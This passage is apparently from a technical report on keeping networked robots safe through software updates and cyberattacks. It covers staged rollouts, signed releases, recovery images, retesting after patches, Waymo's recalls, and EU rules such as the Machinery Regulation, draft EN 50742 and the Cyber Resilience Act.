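If the manufacturer stops at the end of any stage that had an incident, there are about 4 incidents on average. That is a fifth of the number without stages, but there is still an 11 per cent chance that the defect reaches the whole fleet. The calculation also assumes that someone reports every incident and connects it with the update. If people report only half of them, the manufacturer catches the defect in the first stage about 10 per cent of the time.

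Milder warning signs, such as stumbles or sudden braking, provide more information. Suppose healthy robots stumble once every 50 robot-days and a defect adds another stumble every 20 robot-days. In 200 robot-days, a healthy version produces 4 stumbles on average and the defective one 14. An alarm set at 9 stumbles would catch the defective version about 94 per cent of the time and stop a healthy one about 2 per cent of the time. This works only for defects that produce such signs. A fault that causes trouble only on wet ramps may never appear among 100 robots on dry floors, so the first group should include a variety of sites and hardware.

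### An attacker on the release server

Releasing updates in stages offers little protection against an intruder who has taken over the release server, because that server controls when each stage begins. The intruder can send an update to every robot at once or hide the incident reports. If they can also get malicious code signed, they can write it to behave normally for a month and then remove a speed limit on every robot on the same day, which monitoring during the first week would not reveal.

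A scheme like Uptane prevents an intruder on the server from installing unsigned code, but a release that the manufacturer withdrew after the first stage of the rollout still has a valid signature. If the manufacturer learned from the first 100 robots that version 9 makes them fall, the intruder can still send version 9 to the other 9,900.

The robots can prevent this by checking the size of the stage themselves. The manufacturer's staff sign a fraction f for each release with an offline key, starting at 0.01. Each robot hashes its serial number together with the release number, which gives an effectively random value between 0 and 2²⁵⁶, and installs the release only if

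H(serial ‖ release) < f × 2²⁵⁶

About 100 of the 10,000 robots meet the condition, and a different 100 will meet it for the next release. To extend the rollout, the staff sign a new file that raises the fraction f to 0.1, and later another that raises it to 1. They never sign a larger fraction for a version they have withdrawn, so an intruder on the server can't spread that version to more robots. An intruder with the offline keys can sign any fraction, and the only remaining obstacles are the people who approve updates at the robots and the limits built into hardware.

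### A recovery image the running system cannot alter

After an attack on a fleet, the owner needs a way to regain control of the robots. Makris warned in IEEE Spectrum that their software may block repairs, and Akerbeltz made the UR3 hard to repair in a similar way. It changed the default user name and password, closed the network routes that someone might have used to restore the robot, encrypted its programs and disabled the default safety configuration.

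The researchers recorded Akerbeltz taking over a real arm through a USB port on its panel. They did not attack the arm's safety processors or test how the arm would behave near a person with its safety configuration disabled. They warned that such attacks could spread quickly among similar robots, though they were planning a security product for Universal Robots arms. Universal Robots' representatives told them that the robot "is designed to be open".

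A recovery image is a trusted copy of the firmware, kept in memory that the running system can't write to. A person starts it with a button on the robot. The image can be very small if it only checks and installs a current release while the motors stay off. It then matters little if the image is several years old, because it never moves the robot.

A recovered robot may still be vulnerable to the same attack, so it should keep Bluetooth and other unneeded connections off until it has installed the new release. It should then create a new private key in case the intruder could use the old one. The owner also needs offline copies of the robot's own programs and approved safety settings, because the manufacturer's image contains neither. Restoring 10,000 robots at 20 minutes each takes about 3,300 hours, or a little over eight working days for 50 technicians. Robots waiting to be restored should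 stay switched off.

### The manufacturer's own power

Digital signatures keep outsiders from changing a robot's software, but the manufacturer can still sign any change it likes, long after the sale. An owner therefore depends on the company's staff, its security, and any government that can give it orders. If the company goes bankrupt, it may also sell its signing keys along with its other property.

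Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that US congressman John Moolenaar called the Go1's remote-access service intentional and a danger to national security. Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key of an outside company's service, and described such services as a "common feature" of robots on the market. Makris and Finisterre couldn't tell whether the cause was intention or carelessness. They argued that the decision to enable remote access "should always remain with the user, not the manufacturer". This rule is sound in either case, because the service gave the same control to anyone who held the key.

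According to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*, Yarbo at first defended its remote access too, telling Makris that it was a deliberate design decision for solving customers' problems. The robots also had a program that restored certain files when someone deleted them, which could make the remote-access software hard to remove. Yarbo says the program was meant to protect against accidental damage, and that the company is reviewing which files it should restore.

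Owners may not be able to cut the connection. The Hookii mower had a mobile-phone modem that bypassed the owner's Wi-Fi, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found no documented way for the owner to turn it off. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) relays a report by Benn Jordan, who makes videos about technology, that a Unitree robot dog sent suspicious traffic to servers in China. Posch doesn't explain what the traffic contained, so the report is weak evidence of wrongdoing, but it suggests that buyers should record a robot's network traffic before using the robot somewhere sensitive.

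However, if manufacturers lost all remote access to their robots, many robots would be left with known flaws. Even now, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports confirmed fixes for only about half of published robot flaws. In February 2026, a permissions flaw in DJI's Romo vacuums exposed roughly 6,700 machines. DJI fixed it within weeks, and Tatar (2026) reports in *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* that the company sent out the patches automatically. Few owners would have found and installed them as quickly themselves.

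How quickly to release a security patch depends on whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Suppose they take over 1 in 1,000 unpatched robots a day in the fleet of 10,000. A staged release that covers 1 per cent of the fleet for two days and 10 per cent for the next two, before going to every robot, lets them take over about 38 robots that an immediate release would have protected. If one update in 20 has the defect from the earlier example, an immediate release causes 1 incident on average and a staged one 0.2. The immediate release therefore causes fewer incidents overall if at least about 1 in 50 takeovers would lead to an incident. If nobody is exploiting the flaw, the staged release is better.

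A manufacturer can have a fast emergency route to the robots it has sold without having unlimited power over them, provided the route can only restrict what a robot does. The company could use it to turn off a vulnerable Bluetooth service or lower the maximum speed across the fleet overnight. Loosening those restrictions, or replacing code in the safety layer, would still require a person at each site. An intruder who took over the emergency route could slow or stop robots, but could not make them faster or stronger. The safety controller has to enforce this limit, because an update could remove a limit that exists only in the manufacturer's software.

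Server-side repairs often need no consent from owners, since they don't change the robot. SharkNinja made this kind of fix, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-10557* (2026) describes Yarbo's plan to enforce new permissions on its server without any action by users, while also recommending a newer version of the app. Yarbo's robots still needed new firmware, which they could receive only over the internet. The company told owners they could keep their robots offline without losing the warranty and connect briefly when the update was ready. An owner who does this should first clear people from the area and, if possible, disconnect the motors, because until the update is installed, the robot still has the flaws that made it unsafe to connect.

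## Showing that an updated robot is still safe

Owners should install security patches quickly, because attackers can study a patch to find out which flaw it repairs. But a safety assessment covers only the software version the assessor examined. Waiting for a new assessment leaves the robot with a known security flaw, while installing the patch first means running a robot whose stopping distance may have changed.

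Different people often handle cybersecurity and functional safety. Feng and colleagues warn that assessing the two separately can miss risks that come from interactions between software, sensors and actuators. For example, a security engineer may approve a new network driver without knowing that it delays stop messages.

### Why factories put off patches

Quarta and colleagues describe a "patching problem" in factories. An update may stop production for too long or introduce new bugs, so owners delay it, which gives attackers more time to exploit each flaw. The researchers mention a car plant built by KUKA, a maker of industrial robots, where all 259 robots were connected to central control and monitoring systems. If patching and retesting took two hours per robot, such a plant would need 518 hours of work, or more than three weeks for four technicians.

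Owners can reduce the cost by waiting for a planned shutdown. If the next one is 90 days away and attackers take over 1 in 1,000 unpatched robots a day, they would control about 22 of the 259 by then. People who don't expect an attack are likely to see no risk in waiting. More than half of the respondents in the researchers' small survey did not consider cyberattacks a realistic threat, although about 30 per cent had robots accessible from the internet.

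The risk that a patch will introduce new bugs is a better reason to test it on one robot first than to leave every robot unpatched. During the test, the owner can disconnect the other robots from outside networks.

### What to check after a change

After any change to a robot's code or settings, the owner or integrator should go through five steps:

1. Identify the safety functions that the change could affect.
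2. Compare the new code and settings with the assessed ones.
3. Repeat the tests of the affected functions, plus a short set of basic tests.
4. Measure the stopping distance and the contact force.
5. Record the combination of code, settings and equipment that passed.

The inventory described earlier helps with the first step. Start from the component that changed and follow the arrows to every safety function that depends on it, including functions that only use its data or share its processor. The amount of work depends on what changed:

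| What changed | What to check again |
|---|---|
| **An app that cannot affect a safety function** | That the safety layer's code and settings are unchanged, and that the stop button works |
| **Planning or motion software** | Stopping distance, contact force and every function that relies on this software |
| **Motor drive firmware** | All stops and all limits on speed, force and position |
| **Safety settings** | The risk assessment, and every function that uses the settings |
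| **Safety controller code** | The manufacturer's assessment first, then all the safety functions on site |

A cryptographic hash shows whether a software file is identical to the one that was assessed. If it differs, the owner usually can't read the code to see what changed, so they have to ask the manufacturer which safety functions the update affects. Settings need to be compared separately, value by value, because an update may convert them to a new format or restore a default.

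The basic tests should cover the stop button, the enabling switch, the speed limit and the edges of the workspace. They should also check how the robot responds to a few faults, such as an unplugged sensor, and to an attempt to change a safety setting without permission. An update that fixes one security flaw can reopen another, for instance by turning a network service back on.

The stopping test should use the highest permitted speed, the heaviest load and the least favourable posture. For example, an arm may stand 0.85 metres behind a light curtain. In the light-curtain formula S = K × T + C, K is again 1.6 metres per second, and C is 0.13 metres here. If the arm took at most 0.40 seconds to stop before the update, the curtain had to be at least 0.77 metres away. If the longest of 20 stops now takes 0.47 seconds, the curtain has to be 0.88 metres away, so it is 3 centimetres too close.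 The owner has to move the curtain or lower the speed. The longest stop matters more than the average because a person may reach in during any stop.

To measure contact force, a technician lets the robot hit a sensor mounted on a spring about as stiff as the relevant part of the body. The expected peak force is

F = v√(mk)

where v is the speed, m the effective mass and k the stiffness of the spring. For the 10-kilogram arm discussed earlier, moving at 0.5 metres per second against a spring of 25 newtons per millimetre, this gives 250 newtons. The brief limit for the chest is 280. A reading of 310 after an update would show that something is wrong, perhaps that the motors keep pushing for longer after the contact.

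The record should list the hash of the code in every component, the settings, the tool and its mass, the position of guards and sensors, the test results and the person who approved them. After an attack, a technician who restores exactly the recorded combination needs to run only the basic tests, if the hardware is undamaged.

### When changed settings make the installation new

IOActive's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* (2017) quotes the Universal Robots manual, which says that after a change to any safety parameter "the complete robot system shall be considered new". The integrator must then update the overall safety approval, including the risk assessment.

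The rule makes sense because safety settings depend on one another. A higher speed limit lengthens the stopping distance, which affects where the light curtain must stand. But a new analysis can reuse parts of the earlier one. If a technician lowers one speed limit, for example, the integrator can reuse the analysis of the fence and the electrical wiring after checking that it doesn't depend on the speed.

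The sentence in the manual covers settings and doesn't mention an update that changes the safety code and leaves every setting alone. Such an update can alter a robot's behaviour just as much, so the integrator should treat it the same way. (Whether a change makes the robot a new machine in law depends on a separate test, that of substantial modification.)

Lowering a limit requires as much paperwork as raising it, which may discourage owners from making a robot safer. Switching between sets of limits that the integrator approved in advance avoids much of this paperwork.

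### How much failure-free testing can show

Retesting catches mistakes that appear often, but it can't establish the failure rates that safety standards require. Performance level d, for example, requires a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours. If the true rate is a constant λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate of λ or higher with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs a T for which this chance is at most 5 per cent:

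T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a failure rate of one in a million per hour, T is about 3 million hours, or 342 years for one robot running day and night. One failure during the test raises the required total to about 4.7 million hours. Testing for level e would take one robot more than 3,400 years.

A fleet collects hours faster, so a thousand robots that each run 4,000 hours a year reach 3 million in nine months. But the count starts again whenever the code changes. If the manufacturer replaces the safety code every month, the fleet runs each version for about 333,000 hours, which supports a rate of only 9 per million hours, even with no failures. If the safety code stays the same for five years, the fleet runs it for 20 million hours. With no failures, that supports a rate of 0.15 per million hours, which is within level d but not level e. Both rates assume that somebody notices and reports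 every dangerous failure.

Simulation can shorten the test because simulated robots can run faster than real time. At 100 times normal speed, 1,000 of them would finish 3 million hours of testing in 30 hours. However, a simulation can't reveal problems caused by things it leaves out, such as a slow relay or a slippery floor.

The other method is to trigger a safety function more often than people would. Suppose a robot works around the clock and someone stops it once a day. To stay below one dangerous failure per million hours, the stop may fail at most once in about 42,000 attempts. Showing this takes 125,000 successful stops, which a test rig can make in two weeks at one every 10 seconds. This works well for a simple relay circuit but less well for software, because 125,000 stops from one posture are little evidence that the robot will stop safely from others, and a two-week test won't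 catch a bug that appears only after a month of continuous running.

Neither method helps against an attacker, who looks for inputs that the tests left out. The remaining evidence must come from analysis, such as failure data for components, code review and mathematical proof, which is practical only for small programs. If a reviewer reads 150 lines an hour, 5,000 lines of safety code take about 33 hours, while 5 million lines of robot software take about 33,000 hours, or 20 working years. Safety code is therefore easier to test and review if it is small and rarely changes.

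### Separating safety code from everything else

A safety partition contains only the safety functions, and the rest of the robot's software can't interfere with it. The partition can be a separate processor or a protected part of a shared one. If an assessor has shown that the safety functions work whatever the software outside the partition does, that conclusion also covers the next version of that software. The manufacturer can then patch the planner, the camera software or the chatbot without a full reassessment.

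Reassessing the robot only after patches that touch the safety partition can save a lot of work. If a manufacturer issues 24 patches a year and a full reassessment takes six weeks, reassessing after every patch would take 144 weeks of work a year. If only two of those patches touch the safety partition, reassessment would take 12 weeks.

The conclusion must hold for any outside software, including an intruder's. An assessment that relies on the planner to slow down near people no longer holds when somebody patches the planner. The general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, has an annex on keeping programs on one computer from interfering with each other, mainly through memory and timing. For a networked robot, the evidence should cover at least five routes:

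| Route | Evidence that outside software cannot use it |
|---|---|
| **Memory** | Tests in which outside code tries to change the safety code and its data |
| **Processing time** | The slowest response of each safety function while all other software runs at full load |
| **Messages** | Tests with missing, late, malformed and extreme messages |
| **Shared hardware** | An analysis of the power supply, the clock and any device that can write directly to memory |
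| **Updates** | Attempts to replace the safety code through the ordinary update route |

Delays are easy to overlook because the safety code still produces the correct output. If a busy camera program delays a stop by 50 milliseconds, a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels another 6 centimetres before it begins to brake. Reserving a fixed share of processing time for the safety code can prevent this, and running the code on a separate processor avoids most of the problem.

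The tests in the table can reveal interference but can't prove that there is none, for the same reason that testing can't prove a low failure rate. The assessor also needs to analyze the design, for example by checking the circuit diagram to see which chips can write to the safety controller's memory. The assessor has to repeat this analysis only when the partition or its connections change.

Separation helps least on robots that need complex software to stop safely. Every patch to the Unitree G1's walking software, for example, means that the light curtain's distance in the Siemens cell has to be checked again. A wheeled robot with a hardwired stop can keep nearly all its software outside the partition.

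### Software updates in road vehicles

The car industry has the most developed rules for updates. UN Regulation No. 156, which came into force in January 2021, requires a manufacturer to have a software update management system, which is a documented process for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An approval authority audits this process and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The European Union has applied the regulation to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

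Before each update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that will receive it, confirm that the update is compatible with their current software and hardware, and assess whether it affects safety or any system that an authority has approved. If the update affects an approved system such as the steering or the brakes, the manufacturer may need an extended or new approval before releasing it. Otherwise, the manufacturer records its reasons and can release the update.

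The regulation also provides for a number that identifies the software behind each approved system. The number changes when the software changes in a way that matters for the approval, and inspectors can read it from the vehicle. Robot makers could assign a similar number to the software for each safety function, so that an owner could check whether the assessed version was still in place after a patch. The safety controller could report this number through attestation.

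If an over-the-air update fails to install, the vehicle must return to its previous version or enter a safe state. The vehicle must also have enough power to finish the update, and the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive it during an update that would make driving unsafe.

All this depends on the manufacturer recognising what an update affects. An engineer who misses an indirect effect can complete every document correctly and still release a dangerous version.

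### A recall for passing school buses

A 2025 recall by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, involved an indirect effect of this kind. Waymo describes the recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The United States does not apply the UN regulation, so manufacturers there certify their own vehicles and must recall them when they find a safety defect.

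Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no known problem with school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new prediction software, some cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, wrongly concluded that they were in its way, and drove on while the bus was still displaying its stop signals. Comparing files would have shown that the prediction software had changed, but only tracing what depended on its output, or testing the whole car beside a school bus, could have revealed the danger.

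Experience with earlier versions gave little protection. NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. Waymo deployed the new release broadly in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September.

Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The last installation came 56 days after the first incident. Noticing the fault, finding its cause and deciding on the fix took 38 of those days, preparing the release took 6, and installing it took 12. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions caused by the fault.

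Waymo's software update did not stop its vehicles from illegally passing school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district in Texas counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made the update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations in all by mid-January.

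At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Waymo's fix may therefore have removed the original fault without making the cars reliable around school buses. Tests after an update should include any people whose answers the machine depends on.

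In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to decide whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited.

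The rule T ≈ 3/λ can be used to estimate how soon a fleet can judge a repair. The fleet received the 12 citations over about seven weeks, or one per 1.2 million miles at its pace. To show that a repair had cut that rate to a tenth, the fleet would have to drive about 36 million miles without a citation, which would take 18 weeks. The estimate is rough because it treats all miles alike, though most are driven far from any school bus.

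### Restricting first and repairing later

Waymo had similar trouble with freeway construction zones. After its cars drove into several of them in April and May 2026, it updated 3,871 vehicles between 16 and 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The new software was supposed to recognise the zones better and give them higher priority. Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo cars had another 11 incidents in closed lanes, without collisions or injuries. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo recalled its 4,488 vehicles. On 30 November, Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo had stopped all freeway trips and was still working on a final fix.

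A remote change can still protect people quickly if it stops robots from doing something dangerous. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles the same day from operating at times and places with a high risk of such floods. The permanent repair was still in development when Waymo filed the report on 6 May.

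Robot makers can deal with much of the patching conflict in the same way. The emergency route described earlier, which can only restrict what a robot does, gives them time to test a repair. A restriction is usually easier to assess than new behaviour, but someone still has to check that it creates no new danger, such as a robot stopping halfway through lifting a load.

The permanent repair will take longer for robots than for Waymo's cars. Waymo owns its vehicles and can install the same software on thousands of them without asking anyone. A robot manufacturer can test the new code once, but somebody at each site still has to measure how far the arm travels before it stops, because two identical arms may have different tools, loads and distances to the nearest person.

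## Meeting European law and the safety standards

Much of the evidence described so far is still optional for robot makers in Europe, but from 20 January 2027 the law will require some of it for new machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. According to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, it applies in every member state without national laws to carry it out. Robots already in use don't have to meet it unless somebody substantially modifies them.

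### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Annex III of the regulation lists the health and safety requirements for machines. Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, contains five duties:

1. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
2. Hardware that gives access to safety-critical software needs adequate protection, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that hardware.
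3. The manufacturer must identify safety-critical software and data, and protect them adequately against accidental and intentional corruption.
4. The machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and be able to provide this information at any time in an easily accessible form.
5. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to its software or configuration, legitimate or not.

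The third duty covers settings as well as code, so moving a virtual wall counts as corruption, just as altering firmware does. The fourth duty doesn't specify what must supply the version number, so a buyer should ask whether the safety controller does.

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the circumstances and risks call for it. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment, and neither operators nor the machine may change settings in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. Enforcing permitted ranges in the safety controller is one way to meet this requirement. The machine must also log interventions and uploaded versions of safety software, and keep this log for five years after each upload. If a machine's behaviour evolves and it works with some autonomy, it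 must keep data on its software's safety decisions for one year.

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) sets no numerical threshold for "adequately" or "reasonably foreseeable". Its preamble calls for proportionate measures limited to protecting safety. But a manufacturer could hardly argue in 2027 that an attack through a Bluetooth set-up channel or an unsigned update was unforeseeable, because researchers have published several such attacks.

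The legal definition of a safety function covers any function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The definition doesn't include performance levels, so if a manufacturer's risk assessment relies on best-effort obstacle avoidance to protect people, the obstacle avoidance is legally a safety function.

An outside assessor may never see the evidence, because manufacturers need an independent body only for certain categories of machine, which do not include ordinary industrial robots. Authorities can demand the technical documentation, including source code where they need it to check compliance. Customers are entitled only to the instructions and the declaration of conformity, so a buyer who wants more should require it in the purchase contract.

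The regulation also leaves out many household appliances, which generally means robot vacuums, and machines specially designed for military or police use.

### When a change makes someone the manufacturer

A substantial modification is a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market that meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
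- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. They have to assess the risks, prepare the technical documentation, declare that the machine complies and attach the CE marking. If the change affects the safety of only one machine in a production line, the duties cover only that machine. Private users who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

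The likely results for some typical changes are:

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| **The manufacturer sends an update that it planned for** | No, but its risk assessment should have covered the update |
| **A technician replaces a failed motor drive with an identical one** | No |
| **An integrator sets a speed limit within the range in the manual** | No |
| **An owner installs software that lets an arm exceed the manufacturer's maximum speed, so the arm needs a laser scanner and new safety logic** | Yes |
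| **A company changes a humanoid's walking software, and the robot then needs a support frame to keep it from falling on people** | Yes |

The test depends on what the change requires, so the owner in the fourth row can't escape the duties by leaving out the scanner.

Universal Robots' manual treats the whole system as new after a change to any safety parameter, which is stricter than the law. An integrator may therefore have to update the risk assessment without legally becoming the manufacturer.

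### The planned standard EN 50742

A standard can define "adequate protection" more precisely. A machine that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers may also prove compliance in other ways. For example, a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme cited in the Official Journal can support the same presumption for sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1.

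CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, is preparing EN 50742 for these two sections. On 5 October 2026, IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported that the final draft was out for its last vote. By early December there was no sign that the standard had been published or cited in the Official Journal, so manufacturers should check the Journal before relying on it. The details below come from CENELEC's December 2025 draft, and the final text may differ.

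The designer first does an ordinary risk assessment to identify the machine's hazards, then a threat assessment to find ways to defeat the protective measures through each interface. The designer should remove each vulnerability if possible, for instance by eliminating an unnecessary port, and otherwise reduce it. The instructions must explain how users can protect the machine from any vulnerabilities that remain.

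The draft assumes that vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards, only disable protection against existing ones. That is true only if the risk assessment considered everything the motors can do. If the designer of a wheeled robot left stairs out of the assessment because the robot's route has none, an intruder can still steer it to a staircase.

Under the draft, designers consider how likely an attempted attack is to succeed, which the draft calls the attack potential. It depends on the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and the machine's exposure. Designers may not argue that nobody would want to attack their machine, because the draft treats the probability that someone would as unpredictable.

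The attack potential and the severity of the harm determine a safety-related security level (SRSL) for each safety function. SRSL0 is for completely isolated functions and adds no requirements. SRSL1 is for a low attack potential, SRSL2 for a moderate one, and SRSL3 for a significant or critical one. If the injury would be reversible, the designer may instead choose SRSL1 for a moderate attack potential or SRSL2 for a significant one.

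| | SRSL1 | SRSL2 | SRSL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may make changes** | Authenticated and authorised people, programs or devices | The same | Each has a unique identity and specific privileges |
| **Checking code and settings** | At start-up; a checksum is enough | At start-up and periodically; a checksum is enough | At both times, with cryptography |
| **Start-up sequence** | Integrity check | Integrity check | Secure boot |
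| **Messages** | Integrity check | Integrity check | Cryptography that rejects altered and replayed messages |
| **Origin of new safety code and settings** | No check | Signature or equivalent at installation | Signature or equivalent at installation |

All three levels also require checks on input data and a way to detect physical tampering, such as a seal.

SRSL2 has a weakness that SRSL3 fixes. Under SRSL2, the machine must check the source of new settings when they are installed, but afterwards a checksum is enough. An intruder who can write directly to the settings file could change a limit after installation and compute a matching checksum, much as IOActive did with the Universal Robots arms.

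Even SRSL3 doesn't explicitly require a machine to reject an old software version that has a valid signature but known flaws. The logging rules also don't require a record of failed attempts to change a setting, although such attempts can be the first sign of an intruder. Manufacturers should add both protections.

The draft standard covers the machine's connection to the manufacturer's servers but not the servers themselves. A robot can therefore meet the standard even if its manufacturer's update server is poorly protected, provided the robot can resist attacks from a hostile server.

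### The route through IEC 62443

Manufacturers can instead use IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. This route uses three parts of the series, one each for the development process, complete systems and components. It suits companies that already follow these standards for their factory customers.

IEC 62443 has its own security levels, from 1 to 4. The draft selects 12 requirements for a complete machine. It requires level 2 for identification, control of use, system integrity and availability, and level 1 for restricting data flows and responding to events. It has no requirements for confidentiality. A component may fall short of its level if the rest of the machine compensates, but its instructions must state this.

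Level 2 is meant to resist deliberate attacks by people with simple means and ordinary skills. The draft sets the same levels for every machine on the IEC route, whereas its own route becomes stricter as exposure rises. The two routes will often lead to similar protections, but the IEC route might be easier for a manufacturer whose robot is connected to the internet. An assessor should therefore ask which route the manufacturer chose and, if the robot is highly exposed, compare the result with SRSL3.

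### A mobile robot with an arm

IBF Solutions reports that the standard's worked examples include a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane. A comparable robot example is an imaginary 150-kilogram wheeled base with an arm, which moves parts between machines in a factory. Its safety controller limits the base to 1.5 metres per second. At that speed it has about 169 joules of kinetic energy, enough to crush a leg against a wall, so the designer can't justify a lower level by arguing that injuries are reversible.

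An attacker has three routes to the robot's speed limit. The scores below are illustrative and don't come from the standard. Each of the three factors is scored from 1 to 3. A total of 3 or 4 means a low attack potential, 5 or 6 moderate, 7 or 8 significant, and 9 critical.

| Route to the speed limit | Exposure | Attacker's capability | Window of opportunity | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
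| **Remote-service link through the internet, always on** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | SRSL3 |
| **Factory Wi-Fi, within range of the building** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | SRSL2 |
| **Service port in a locked cabinet** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | SRSL1 |

The speed limit needs SRSL3 because an intruder will use the easiest route. A stop button wired straight to the motor power can stay at SRSL0 because it has no external interface.

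If the manufacturer removed the remote-service link, the speed limit would need only SRSL2. If the link stayed but worked only for two hours a month, when somebody turned a key on the robot, the window score would fall to 1 and the total to 6, which also gives SRSL2. That level is too low, because an intruder needs to get in only once and the link is as exposed as before during those two hours. The draft itself suggests SRSL3 for connections to untrusted networks such as the internet.

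A designer also needs good reasons for a low capability score, since an AI agent has already done most of the work of finding flaws in consumer robots. Raising the score from 2 to 3 for the Wi-Fi route brings the total to 7 and raises the level to SRSL3.

For SRSL3, an assessor should ask for the results of tests as well as documents:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Who can change the speed limit?** | A list of accounts and their privileges, and a failed attempt from an operator's account |
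| **Does the robot detect altered settings?** | A test in which it refuses an altered file that has a correct checksum, both at start-up and while running |
| **Does every part start only trusted code?** | A test with altered firmware in a motor drive, after which the motors stay off |
| **Does it reject old messages?** | A recorded command that the robot ignores the second time |
| **Does it check updates?** | Refusal of an unsigned update and of an old, signed one |
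| **Which software is installed?** | Version numbers from the safety controller that match the technical documentation |
| **Does it record changes?** | A log entry for a test change, proof that the log lasts five years, and a failed attempt to delete it without authority |
| **Do the security checks slow the safety functions?** | Stopping times with all the checks active |

The last row matters because the draft forbids security measures that harm functional safety. If checking a message takes 20 milliseconds, this robot travels another 3 centimetres before it begins to brake, so its distance from people must allow for the extra travel.

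### Reporting and updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products with software and a data connection, including robot vacuums. As adopted, its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send three reports to the authorities:

- an early warning within 24 hours;
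- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, with a final report due a month after the 72-hour notification. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. These duties cover products sold before the Act applied. A researcher's discovery of a flaw doesn't trigger them if nobody is known to be exploiting it, so the Shark vacuum flaw, for example, might not have required a report.

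The other main duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then, new products must have no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale. The manufacturer must fix flaws found later without delay throughout a support period, which must last at least five years unless the product is expected to be used for less time. The period must reflect how long the product is expected to be used, so five years would be hard to justify for a robot arm built to last 20. Security updates must generally be free, and each must remain available for at least ten years. Manufacturers must also have a policy for handling reports of flaws, so Hypershell's refusal to pursue such reports would break the rules for new products.

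Manufacturers must deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. Separate delivery helps with reassessment, because a small repair usually affects fewer safety functions than a release that also changes how the robot moves. For many products, the Act favours automatic security updates by default, with a way to opt out, but its preamble notes that they may not suit industrial equipment.

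The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard supporting the Act came out on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 are in preparation. This standard sets out general principles, and its scope can include a manufacturer's cloud services, which EN 50742 leaves out.

### The dispute over the starting date

On 20 January 2026, a year before the Machinery Regulation was due to apply, industry groups asked the Commission to postpone section 1.1.9 and the logging rule in section 1.2.1 until 11 December 2027. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), they argued that the requirements were unclear, that the standards would not arrive until late 2026, and that manufacturers might have to redesign their machines twice, first for this regulation and then for the Cyber Resilience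 Act. They said small companies would find this especially hard.

The groups were right about the standards, since EN 50742 was still in its final vote that October. A company now designing a safety controller can't be sure it will match the published standard.

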